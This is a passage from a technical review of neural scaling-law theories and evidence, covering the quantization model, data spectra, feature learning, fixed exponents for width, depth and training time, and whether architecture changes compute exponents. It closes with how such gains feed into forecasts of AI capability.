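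The evidence from language is weaker. The measured α of 0.083 comes from six Pythia models and implies that the frequencies of quanta fall with a slope of −1.08 on logarithmic axes. To check this, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicts well and grouped those with similar gradients, assuming that the model uses the same skill for them. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is equally consistent with the predicted −1.08 and with the −1.35 implied by the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.35. On the artificial task, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1.

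As models grow, their predictions of most tokens also improve gradually. The theory can explain this if many quanta help predict a single token, but Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions. Its model suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel.

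### The spectrum of the data

Another group of theories replaces separate skills with directions in which data vary. The covariance spectrum lists how much the data vary along each independent direction, from the most to the least. Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, assume that the variance along the i-th direction falls as i^(−b), with b above 1. (Their paper prints this power as −1/b, but only −b is consistent with their result.)

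They analyse kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a fixed set of features and penalises large coefficients. A penalty of strength λ suppresses the directions whose variance is well below λ. This causes an error of about λ^(2s), where s is larger for smoother targets. About λ^(−1/b) directions remain, and the noise in D examples adds an error of about 1/D for each. The total is

λ^(2s) + λ^(−1/b)/D

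The best λ makes the two terms shrink at the same rate, and the error then falls as

D^(−2s/(2s + 1/b))

This exponent has the same form as Havrilla and Liao's data exponent, with 1/b in place of the dimension. At s = 1/4, raising b from 1.25 to 2.5 raises the exponent from 0.38 to 0.56. Bi and Calhoun call data redundant when its spectrum falls slowly, so in their terms redundancy slows learning.

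They prove that an invertible linear change of the features doesn't change the exponent, provided that it doesn't stretch or shrink any direction without limit, and their simulations agree. When data come from several sources, the source with the flattest spectrum sets the exponent. The extension to transformers is less certain, because it assumes that the spectrum keeps a power-law tail while the network trains. An observed exponent can't confirm the formula by itself, since many combinations of s and b give the same value.

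### Features that change during training

Networks don't keep a fixed set of features. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, calculated what happens when features adapt, using a simplified two-layer network. Suppose that with fixed features the squared error falls with training time t as t^(−r). The number r is larger when the target suits the network's initial features. If r is above 1, which they call an easy task, feature learning can lower the error but leaves the exponent at r. If r is below 1, a hard task, the exponent rises from r to

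2r/(1 + r)

At r = 0.5 this exponent is 0.67, and for very hard tasks it is almost twice r. The exponent improves because the network strengthens its useful features. On a hard task this strengthening never stops, so the network learns the finer components of the target increasingly earlier than a network with fixed features does.

The parameter exponent doesn't improve in this model, because a network with N features can capture at most about N components of the target, however it weights them. The compute exponent therefore improves less than the training-time exponent. With a parameter exponent of 1 and r = 0.5, the compute exponent rises from 1/3 to 2/5.

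Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula on MLPs that learned functions of a single angle, and the measured exponents closely matched the predicted ones. The formula also worked for networks trained on a million generated images of handwritten digits. On five million images similar to those in CIFAR-10, convolutional networks improved at the predicted rate at first, then faster than predicted. All these tests used squared error and plain gradient descent. Language models are trained with cross-entropy and more elaborate optimizers, so it is unknown whether the formula applies to them.

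In the experiments with angles, r depends on the activation function as well as the target. If the target's k-th wave has an amplitude of 1/k, r is 1/2 for an ordinary ReLU but 1/4 for a squared ReLU, which gives training-time exponents of 0.67 and 0.4. The parameter exponent is 1 in both cases. This matters for anyone who wants to replace the MLP, because a different activation function can change how fast a network learns without changing how its final error depends on size. It also fits what Wang and colleagues found, that MLPs with powers of the ReLU trained worse than standard ones.

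### Exponents from the statistics of text

Cagnetta and colleagues predicted the data exponent for natural language from two measurements of the text. The first is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context grows. With n previous tokens, this uncertainty exceeds its long-context limit by an amount proportional to n^(−g). The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens falls as they get further apart. At a distance of n tokens, it is proportional to n^(−c).

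A training set of D tokens contains chance correlations of about D^(−1/2). A real correlation is detectable only if it is stronger than that, so the model can make use of tokens up to a distance n* that grows as D^(1/(2c)). If it quickly learns to use everything within that distance well, what remains is the cost of ignoring more distant tokens, and the reducible loss is proportional to

(n*)^(−g) = D^(−g/(2c))

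| Text | g | c | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, doubling the usable distance takes about 3.4 times as much text and lowers the reducible loss by 20 per cent. The learning curves of two kinds of transformer agreed with the predictions on both collections, and none of the formula's constants were fitted to those curves. In a more detailed test, Cagnetta and colleagues measured a separate learning curve for each context length. When they rescaled the axes using g and c, nearly all the curves fell on a single curve, as the theory predicted.

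The tests reached usable distances of only a few tens of tokens, but current models handle contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. The assumption that models learn quickly within the usable distance also depends on the architecture. Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, which would have much worse exponents. They think many deep architectures might share the same exponent and differ only in the constant. But convolutional networks scaled faster than transformers on their own synthetic languages, which they take as a sign that better exponents may be possible.

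*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency falls roughly as a power of its rank. Under stated assumptions, this makes the vocabulary of a text grow as a power of its length (Heaps' law). The information in the text then follows a similar pattern (Hilberg's hypothesis), and limits on data, parameters and compute turn that pattern into scaling laws. Cagnetta and colleagues call the construction highly stylised and doubt that it captures long-range dependencies.

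Power-law scaling may not require power laws in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues found it in networks trained on random walks on graphs, where the data had no explicit power law.

### Fixed exponents for time, width and depth

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that current language models all have the same exponents, because these come from mechanisms that hardly depend on the text or on details of the architecture. Theirs is a position paper that combines the results of three earlier ones. Ziming Liu, the lead author of the original KAN paper, is a co-author of all three, though not of the position paper, whose first author is Yizhou Liu. The proposed law is

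L = L₀ + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

Here L₀ is the irreducible loss, m is the width and ℓ is the number of layers. Training time τ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The text and the architecture affect only the constants c_τ, c_m and c_ℓ.

The time term comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's token scores into probabilities. When the right distribution is sharply peaked, as it often is for the next token, softmax becomes strongly nonlinear and the gradients shrink as a power law. With an exponent of 1/3, this term halves each time the total training time grows eightfold. If every step uses new text and the batch size and learning rate don't change, D is proportional to τ, so the data exponent is also 1/3.

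The width term comes from superposition. A space with m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, but language models represent far more features than that, so the features' directions overlap and the features interfere. For random directions, the average squared overlap is 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) shows in a toy model when this applies. Under weak superposition, the network represents the most frequent features and drops the others. The loss is then the total frequency of the dropped features, much as in the quantization model, and its exponent depends on the data. Under strong superposition, the network represents nearly every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between their representations. The measured width exponent of public language models was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted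 1. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), this supports the theory's account of the output layer but doesn't identify what causes the scaling in the rest of the network.

The depth term is based on the assumption that most layers do similar work, each making a small correction to the same internal state. If their errors are independent, averaging over ℓ layers divides the squared error by ℓ. If the layers instead approximated a smooth process in ever finer steps, the term would fall as ℓ^(−3). Liu and Gore report that evidence from language models favours averaging.

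### From width and depth to parameters and compute

A transformer has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters outside the embeddings. Keeping N fixed while making the network 1 per cent wider requires making it about 2 per cent shallower. The width term then falls by 1 per cent and the depth term rises by 2 per cent. At the best shape these changes cancel, so

c_m/m = 2·c_ℓ/ℓ

The best ratio of width to depth is therefore c_m/(2c_ℓ) at every size. Since m and ℓ grow in proportion, N grows as m³, and both terms fall as N^(−1/3).

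With exponents of 1/3 in both parameters and data, the rule for compute gives 1/γ = 3 + 3, so γ = 1/6, which lies between the two Chinchilla estimates. When compute is split optimally, limited training time accounts for half of the reducible loss, limited width for a third and limited depth for a sixth.

### How well the fixed exponents fit

Liu and Gore fitted the law to three families of models: Pythia, Chinchilla and the more recent Farseer. They fixed the exponents at their theoretical values and adjusted only the constants. As a check, they repeated most of the fits with free exponents.

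| Models | Resource | Predicted exponent | Exponent in a free fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Training time | 0.333 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | Data | 0.333 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer | Data | 0.333 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Farseer | Parameters | 0.333 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The time and data exponents are the best supported. Liu and Gore call their Pythia results for width and depth less conclusive, because the models span a limited range of sizes. The Pythia fit also used only six final losses to determine three constants. The Farseer models can't be used to separate the effects of width and depth, because the two stay in proportion across the models.

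The free exponents for width in Chinchilla and for parameters in Farseer are two to three standard errors below the predictions. Liu and Gore describe them as broadly consistent with the predictions. The gap is small for compute. The free Farseer exponents give γ = 0.161, so halving the reducible loss takes about 73 times the compute instead of the predicted 64 times.

Their choice of data probably improves the agreement. They excluded 10 of 245 Chinchilla runs and 80 of 404 Farseer runs as insufficiently trained, and chose these numbers to minimise the uncertainty of the fit with fixed exponents. They also found that the compute-optimal losses of both families follow C^(−1/6) almost perfectly, but they adjusted the irreducible loss in that fit, which can hide a somewhat different exponent.

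The data exponent of 1/3 is about twice what Cagnetta and colleagues predicted and measured. Liu and Gore suggest that both values could be right. Early in training, when a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens, the exponent may depend on the text. It would then rise to 1/3 as the predictions become sharper. If so, the statistics of text would be of little use for predicting the exponents of large, well-trained models.

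### What a better replacement for the MLP would change

The theories give different answers to what would happen if something that approximates functions better replaced the MLPs in a transformer.

| Theory | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Quantization model | Better constant, same exponent |
| Spectral account | Better exponent only if the spectrum falls faster |
| Feature learning | Possibly a better exponent in training time on hard tasks |
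| Statistics of text | Better constant, same exponent, for most deep networks |
| Fixed exponents | Better constant, same exponent |

In the quantization model, a layer that stores each quantum in half as many parameters has the same effect as doubling N, which leaves the exponent unchanged. The exponent could improve only if rare quanta take more parameters than common ones. Suppose the n-th quantum takes a number of parameters proportional to n^z. The first n quanta then take about n^(1+z) parameters, and the exponent is α/(1+z). A layer that stored every quantum in the same number of parameters would raise the exponent to α, but Michaud and colleagues assume that all quanta already take the same number.

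In the spectral account, Bi and Calhoun treat a transformer's spectrum as a combination of contributions from attention and from the MLPs, and the flattest contribution sets the exponent. If attention is the bottleneck, better MLPs would therefore not change the exponent. The feature-learning model makes no direct prediction for language, since nobody has measured r for a language model with different kinds of layer.

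Liu and Gore expect a change of activation function to affect mainly c_ℓ, the constant for depth. By their formulas, the reducible loss at the best shape and split is proportional to c_ℓ^(1/6), so halving c_ℓ would lower it by 11 per cent. Because the compute exponent is also 1/6, this would be equivalent to doubling the compute at every budget, if the new layer needs no extra parameters or operations.

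Their law also limits how much a more radical improvement to the layers could help. If better layers made the depth term fall as ℓ^(−3), the parameter exponent would rise from 1/3 to 3/7 and the compute exponent from 1/6 to 3/16. If the depth term vanished, a network with a fixed number of layers could use all its extra parameters for width. The parameter exponent would then be 1/2 and the compute exponent 1/5, and halving the reducible loss would take 32 times the compute instead of 64. Raising the exponents further would require a layer that also reduces interference between features or speeds up the slow final part of training.

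Liu and Gore present the fixed exponents as a hypothesis that needs more testing, and they cite preliminary evidence that other sets of exponents exist. Wang lists experiments for and against the hypothesis, including one in which a transformer that runs its middle layers twice had a steeper compute curve than a standard one.

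## Whether architecture changes the exponent in language modelling

In most comparisons of language models, a better architecture improves the scaling constant and leaves the exponent almost unchanged, as the fixed-exponent hypothesis predicts. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found the same pattern when it fitted several formulas to the results of past models. Some formulas let the exponents for parameters and data improve over time, but the estimated rates of improvement were very small, and letting the exponents change did little to improve the predictions. However, a formula that assumes a steady rate of change could miss a single jump, and the most likely place for one is the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

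### LSTMs and transformers

An LSTM carries a fixed-size summary from one token to the next, while a transformer can look back at every earlier token in its context. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones. Sharma and Kaplan took this comparison as evidence that the two designs differ by a constant factor, whereas Chen and colleagues cite it as a case where transformers have the better parameter exponent.

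Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured compute exponents directly. They trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million on web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They also trained a transformer with older components, including the activation function in its MLPs. All the fits use an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats.

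| Network | Compute exponent | Growth in compute to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000 times |
| Transformer with older components | 0.089 | about 2,400 times |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700 times |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats. By the multiplier formula, the transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold.

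These exponents are well below the Chinchilla estimates of 0.155 and 0.178, but Gundlach and colleagues point out that Hoffmann and colleagues used different text and a different tokenizer. It is therefore safest to compare exponents within a single study.

The LSTM result also depends on how the networks were enlarged. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the embedding table holds about 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters, but less than half of the largest transformer's. Enlarging the LSTM therefore mostly enlarged this table, which may have worsened its exponent, but an LSTM with two layers did even worse. Training also limited the LSTM, because the error signal reached back only 32 tokens. But the texts were only 128 tokens long, which probably favoured the LSTM, given its weakness on later tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs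 and accept that more tuning could improve the LSTM exponent.

### Ten architectures with one recipe

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures by training over 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The standard transformer generally had the best slope, although other designs had lower losses at some sizes. The table gives the losses for four of the ten, at sizes from roughly 20 million to 2–3 billion parameters.

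| Network | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Transformer with gated MLPs | 2.35 | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |

The gated MLP is the most relevant case for replacing the MLP. It multiplies two sets of hidden values and leaves the attention step unchanged. Its clear lead over the standard model at the smallest size was gone at the largest. Part of that lead may come from having more parameters, since the smallest gated model had 26 million and the smallest standard model had 16 million.

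The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, started slightly ahead of the standard transformer and ended behind it. Performer replaces attention with an approximation whose compute grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Its loss fell by 0.07 between the base and large sizes, half as much as the standard transformer's.

These results show that the ranking of architectures can change with scale, but they are weaker evidence about exponents. Tay and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps with the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule, so a design that needs different settings as it grows would appear to scale badly. They also summarised each architecture by the slope of a straight line, which isn't the exponent of the reducible loss along the compute-optimal frontier.

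### Experts, recurrence and linear attention

Mixture-of-experts models might have a better exponent, although Zoubeirou a Mayaki's worst-case bounds give them the same one as ordinary transformers. Chen and colleagues cite 2024 scaling laws by Krajewski and colleagues, which predict that the compute advantage of these models grows with the training budget and that choosing the best expert size increases it further. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test mixture-of-experts models and, based on earlier literature, count them as a constant twofold gain. Tay and colleagues' results don't settle whether the advantage grows or stays constant, because their largest mixture-of-experts model, with nearly 30 billion parameters, had a higher loss than one with 3.9 billion. They say they scaled it poorly and warn against relying on that result.

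Wang lists a looped transformer, which is also a mixture-of-experts model, as evidence against fixed exponents. As Wang describes the experiment, the looped and unlooped versions had nearly the same total parameters and operations per token, and the looped one had the steeper compute curve. But they also differed in width, number of experts and attention settings, so looping may not explain the steeper curve.

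Newer recurrent models do better than the old LSTM. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, and finds that xLSTM reaches a lower training loss for the same compute. Its advantage grows with context length, because the compute it needs rises in proportion to length while the compute needed for attention rises faster. The advantage doesn't necessarily grow with total compute.

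Other forms of linear attention may not scale as poorly as Performer. *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) modified linear attention and found that its loss followed a power law similar to that of standard attention. However, it tested only three sizes of an image network trained on captioned pictures, so the result is weak evidence about language modelling.

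### An operator, loops and growth

Chen and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that architecture can change the exponent in language modelling. They divide a transformer's layers about equally into a prelude, a core and a coda, then change how the network uses the core.

The **boundary operator** acts on the running state that passes through the network. Each layer adds its output to this state, which tends to grow with depth, so later layers change it by a smaller proportion. The operator rescales the state h to a standard size and adds back the prelude's output e:

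BO(h, e) = Norm(h) + αe

Here α is a number chosen in advance. The network applies the operator before each pass through the core and again before the coda. This adds very little computation.

**Looping** means running the core several times with the same weights. A model with two prelude layers, three core layers and three coda layers runs 8 layers with one pass, 11 with two and 17 with four, but stores only 8 in each case. In an untied version, each pass has its own weights, so the network is an ordinary deep transformer with the operator added.

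**Growth** means increasing the number of passes during training. Chen and colleagues start with two passes and switch to four once half to four-fifths of the training tokens have been used. The untied version copies the trained core at that point and then trains the copies separately. Early training therefore takes less compute than if the model had all its layers from the start.

### A separate recipe for each architecture

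Chen and colleagues tuned each architecture separately, because otherwise a difference in slope might only reflect a difference in tuning. For the main designs, they first adjusted the training settings on a small model with one billion tokens. Then they found the best number of tokens per parameter, which was 5 for the standard transformer, 6 with the operator and 7 or 8 with growth. For growing models, they also chose when to add the extra passes. Finally, they fitted a rule for lowering the learning rate as models get larger.

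With these recipes, they trained seven or eight sizes of each architecture on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using about 10^18 to 10^20 operations. The standard transformers had 120 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The multipliers are relative to the standard transformer.

| Variant | Multiplier at 10^18 operations | Multiplier at 10^20 operations |
|---|---|---|
| More layers, no operator | about 1.08 | about 1.08 |
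| Operator, one pass | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Operator, two untied passes | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Operator, growth from two to four untied passes | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Extra depth alone gives a constant gain. The model with two untied passes runs the same layers as the deeper model without the operator, so the difference between them comes from the operator. This difference is a factor of 1.10 at the smaller budget and 1.24 at the larger, and growth adds further factors of 1.09 and 1.16 respectively. The gains from depth, the operator and growth multiply to 1.30 at the smaller budget and 1.55 at the larger.

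Sharing weights between passes makes little difference to the slope. The growing model with separate weights was 1.16 times as efficient as the one with shared weights at 10^18 operations, and 1.14 times as efficient at 10^20. A growing model with shared weights still reached a multiplier of 1.36 with no more stored parameters than a standard transformer. Growing models had a larger advantage when Chen and colleagues measured training time instead of operations.

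The exponents differ only slightly. The fitted exponent is 0.1113 for the standard transformer and 0.1168 for the untied growing model, about 5 per cent higher. Halving the reducible loss takes about 510 times as much compute with the standard transformer and 380 times as much with the growing model.

Looping had a separate benefit when text was scarce. On fresh text, one or two passes through the core were best at every budget. When Chen and colleagues trained for ten rounds on the same 100 million tokens, the best number of passes rose from about one to about seven as compute grew. Models with more passes matched the one-pass model's best loss with less than half the compute. Larger models overfitted the repeated text, whereas extra passes add depth without more parameters.

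### Whether the difference in slope is real

The irreducible loss that Chen and colleagues use for all variants is an unlikely source of error. If their value were too high, a variant with a better constant would also appear to have a slightly better exponent, because its losses would be closer to the assumed irreducible loss. For models 1.2 nats above the true irreducible loss, an overestimate of 0.1 nats would raise the apparent exponent of a variant with a constant multiplier of 1.4 by less than half a per cent. The measured difference in exponent is ten times that. The multipliers in the table also hardly depend on the irreducible loss, because they come from interpolating between trained models.

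Tuning is a more serious concern because the effect on loss is so small. For a model 1 nat above the floor, the rise in the operator's multiplier from 1.12 to 1.25 corresponds to only about 0.012 nats of loss, and the rise for untied growth to about 0.02. Using the standard transformer's settings for the operator model raises its loss by 0.008 nats at the size where Chen and colleagues tuned both models. When they used those settings at every size, the operator's advantage stopped growing with scale, so poor tuning can hide a better exponent.

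The choice of learning rate can also make a variant's exponent look better than it is. When Chen and colleagues kept the learning rate the same at all sizes, the looped and growing models had an even larger advantage, because the standard transformer depends more on lowering its learning rate as it grows. They fitted the rule for lowering it on models with 210 to 330 million parameters and applied it to models with up to 1.8 billion. A twofold error in the learning rate raises the standard transformer's loss by about 0.015 nats. If the rule were wrong by that much for the largest models, the error could explain most of the effect.

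How researchers divide compute between parameters and data can also distort a slope. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, beyond a certain budget, a transformer trained with Kaplan and colleagues' split falls further and further behind one trained with the Chinchilla split. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, it needs 3.7 times as much compute. Chen and colleagues largely avoided this problem by choosing the number of tokens per parameter for each architecture. But they used the same batch size throughout, and the best batch size may differ between architectures or change with scale.

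Whether a 5 per cent difference counts as a better exponent is partly a matter of judgement. Gundlach and colleagues' modern transformer has an exponent of 0.093, compared with 0.089 for the one with older components. This difference is also nearly 5 per cent, and it implies a multiplier that grows by about 22 per cent over a hundredfold increase in compute. Chen and colleagues' multiplier for untied growth rose by 19 per cent over the same range. Chen and colleagues describe their result as a better exponent, but Gundlach and colleagues treat an effect of about the same size as negligible and describe the improvements since 2017 as independent of scale.

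### The test at 7.4 billion parameters

A difference this small matters only if it persists over many orders of magnitude. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb filtered for educational text, where the exponents were 0.1095 for the standard transformer and 0.1146 for untied growth. They then trained a model that grew from 5 billion to 7.4 billion parameters, using 1.23 × 10^21 operations, eight times as many as the largest run in the fits.

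The model's loss was 0.03 nats below the prediction. This is good evidence that growth keeps working at a larger scale, but it doesn't directly test the difference in exponents, because the team didn't train a standard transformer with the same compute. The reported multiplier of 1.8 at this budget therefore comes from comparing two fitted curves. If the reducible loss was about 0.8 nats, that multiplier corresponds to a gap of only about 0.05 nats between the architectures, and an error of 0.03 nats is more than half of that. The multiplier would have been about the same if a standard transformer had also beaten its forecast by 0.03 nats, and smaller if it had beaten it by more.

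The same curves give a multiplier of 2.7 at 10^25 operations, about the budget of a modern training run, but this figure depends heavily on the exponents. The exponents for FineWeb had standard errors below 0.001. If the two FineWeb-Edu exponents were wrong by up to 0.001 in opposite directions and the multiplier at 10^20 stayed at 1.6, the multiplier at 10^25 could be between about 2.2 and 3.2. This range doesn't account for errors in tuning or the possibility that the power laws bend.

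Chen and colleagues also compared the 7.4-billion-parameter model with the 13-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020. On CORE, an average over 22 language tests that corrects for guessing, the new model scored 0.387 and GPT-3 scored 0.385. The new model used about a nineteenth of the compute. But the two models were trained on different text, and the GPT-3 score is an estimate from a separate evaluation, so Chen and colleagues call the comparison indicative.

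Most of this gain probably doesn't come from the architecture. According to their projections, a standard transformer trained on FineWeb-Edu would need 2.5 to 3.5 times as much compute as the growing model to match the GPT-3 models. The remaining factor of roughly 5 to 8 would come from better text, better optimizers and other changes since 2020.

### Depth that the network can use

Chen and colleagues explain their results by computational depth, their term for the number of layers that meaningfully affect the prediction. A standard transformer can waste depth because its later layers barely change the running state, or because it spends compute early in training on layers it only needs later. They suggest that the wasted share grows as models get deeper, in which case avoiding the waste improves the exponent as well as the constant.

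The running state after each layer can be converted into a prediction for the next token. Usable depth is roughly the number of layers it takes for this prediction to come close to the final one. At 10^20 operations, the measured usable depth was 20 layers for the deeper transformer without the operator, 24 for the model that runs the same layers with it, and 36 for the growing model.

This is only partial support. The figures of 24 and 36 equal the total number of layers these models run at their largest size, so the gain from growth may come only from the extra layers. The model with the operator and a single pass has almost the same usable depth as the standard transformer, yet its multiplier still rises from 1.12 to 1.25. Usable depth therefore does not capture everything the operator does.

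Chen and colleagues got better evidence by keeping the number of layers at 11 and increasing only the width. The operator's advantage then stayed constant, so the better exponent seems to require models that get deeper as they grow. The optimizer may matter for the same reason. Chen's team used Muon for most weights, and its advantage over Adam stayed constant when only width increased but shrank when depth increased too.

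None of these variants uses a lower-dimensional representation of the target. They all use the same kind of MLP and differ in how layers are connected and when they start training. The results weaken the claim that architecture can never change the exponent for language, but they don't support the argument that KANs would change it by fitting functions more efficiently.

### Which measurement would settle the matter

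Liu and Gore list normalisation among the design choices that should affect only the constants in their law. The boundary operator mostly changes normalisation, so its rising multiplier directly challenges the fixed-exponent hypothesis.

The exponents are also lower than the predicted compute exponent of 1/6, or 0.167. Assuming a higher irreducible loss would raise them, but for a model whose loss is 1.2 nats above Chen and colleagues' estimate of the irreducible loss, that estimate would have to be about 0.4 nats higher to give 1/6. The published estimates for web text that Gundlach and colleagues list differ by at most 0.33 nats, ranging from 1.68 to 2.01. Liu and Gore could reply that their law applies to large, well-trained models, whereas these were small or had seen few tokens per parameter.

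A multiplier that rises over two orders of magnitude can't settle whether the architecture changes the exponent. In Liu and Gore's law, limited depth accounts for a sixth of the reducible loss when compute is split optimally. Suppose the operator made this part shrink faster than in a standard transformer, while the parts due to width and training time stayed the same. The multiplier would rise at first, but even removing the depth part completely would lower the reducible loss by only a sixth. At a compute exponent of 1/6, that corresponds to a multiplier of (6/5)^6, or about 3. With a fixed ratio of width to depth, as in Chen and colleagues' main experiments, the multiplier would level off at about 3 and the compute exponent would return to 1/6. They project a multiplier of 2.7 at 10^25 operations, which is still below that limit.

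A more decisive experiment would measure the exponents for depth, width and training time separately, with and without the operator, varying one while fixing the other two and retuning the learning rate at every size. If the hypothesis is right, the loss due to limited depth should fall as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers, in both architectures, with only the constants differing. If Chen and colleagues are right, it should fall faster with the operator.

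The experiment with 11 layers is hard to reconcile with the additive form of the law. If the operator only reduced a separate depth term, the gap in loss between the two architectures would stay the same as width increased, while the rest of the loss kept shrinking. The multiplier should therefore have risen, but it stayed constant. The range of widths may have been too narrow to show the rise, and experiments over a wider range at several fixed depths would test this.

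## What a better exponent would mean for capability forecasts

Chen and colleagues project that at 10^25 operations a standard transformer would need 2.7 times as much compute as their growing model to reach the same loss. The effect of such a gain on a forecast of AI capability depends on how fast everything else improves and whether the gain keeps growing with scale.

### Effective compute

Forecasts usually combine two trends. Developers use more compute for training every year, while better algorithms and data lower the compute that a given level of capability takes. Researchers call the product effective compute, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from an organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains:

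effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If a new method needs 10^24 operations to match the performance an older method reached with 10^25, the efficiency gain is 10. Efficiency gain is the same measure as the compute multiplier, except that it also counts improvements from better training data.

Growth rates also multiply, so if training compute grows fivefold and methods become six times as efficient each year, effective compute grows thirtyfold a year. Fivefold is a round assumption, slightly above the 4.1-fold trend for notable models that Gundlach and colleagues cite. Individual developers don't follow such trends smoothly. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, and applied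 it to a smaller model.

The next step is to convert effective compute into capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using only benchmark scores. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method to newer data, with different units. Among models trained with the same recipe, they expect

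capability = k·ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units.

They also linked capability to the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes half the time. Each extra unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by about 40, so ten times the effective compute multiplies it by about four. The capability of the best models has risen by 0.55 units a year, which doubles the time horizon roughly every four months.

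### Estimates of the efficiency gain

Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, then calculated that b rose by 0.297 a year for models at the frontier. Achieving the same rise with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute each year. This estimate depends heavily on k, which ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across the families. It is 20 times a year with the lowest k and 4 times with the highest.

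Other estimates vary just as widely.

| Source | Efficiency gain per year | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | Losses of past models |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1 to 50 | Benchmark scores |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 to 50 | Best guess, including post-training |

MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gives higher estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The median of the trends it measured is 16 times a year, and it forecasts about 20 times for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. At the low end, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between roughly 3 and 4 times a year.

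The spread exists partly because developers rarely publish their training compute, and partly because many small models learn from the outputs of larger ones, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. If researchers leave out the compute used to train the larger model, distillation looks like a large efficiency gain, but it doesn't help anyone build a model better than the largest one.

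Controlled experiments give much lower numbers. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and trained models with up to 10^19 operations. Switching to newer text helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and switching to newer recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times. The combined gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. That is well below the product of the separate gains, 44, so the two may partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined changes to the model and its training, measuring a gain of 7.9 times when the product of the individual gains was 21.7.

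Patel and Han warn that their models were too small to show gains that appear only at scale. They also tested a single set of relatively easy benchmarks and did not study reinforcement learning, which they consider the source of much recent progress.

### When the gain depends on scale

Multiplying compute growth by a fixed yearly efficiency gain assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every budget. If the new method has a different exponent, the proportion saved depends on the budget, and some of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from using more compute.

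*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the transformer was worth about a sevenfold increase in compute, or nearly two years of progress. Gundlach and colleagues instead let its advantage over the LSTM grow with scale. By their extrapolation, all the changes they considered would together increase compute efficiency over an LSTM by a factor of 3,360 at the scale of 2023, about 10^22 operations, but by only about 20 at 10^16 operations.

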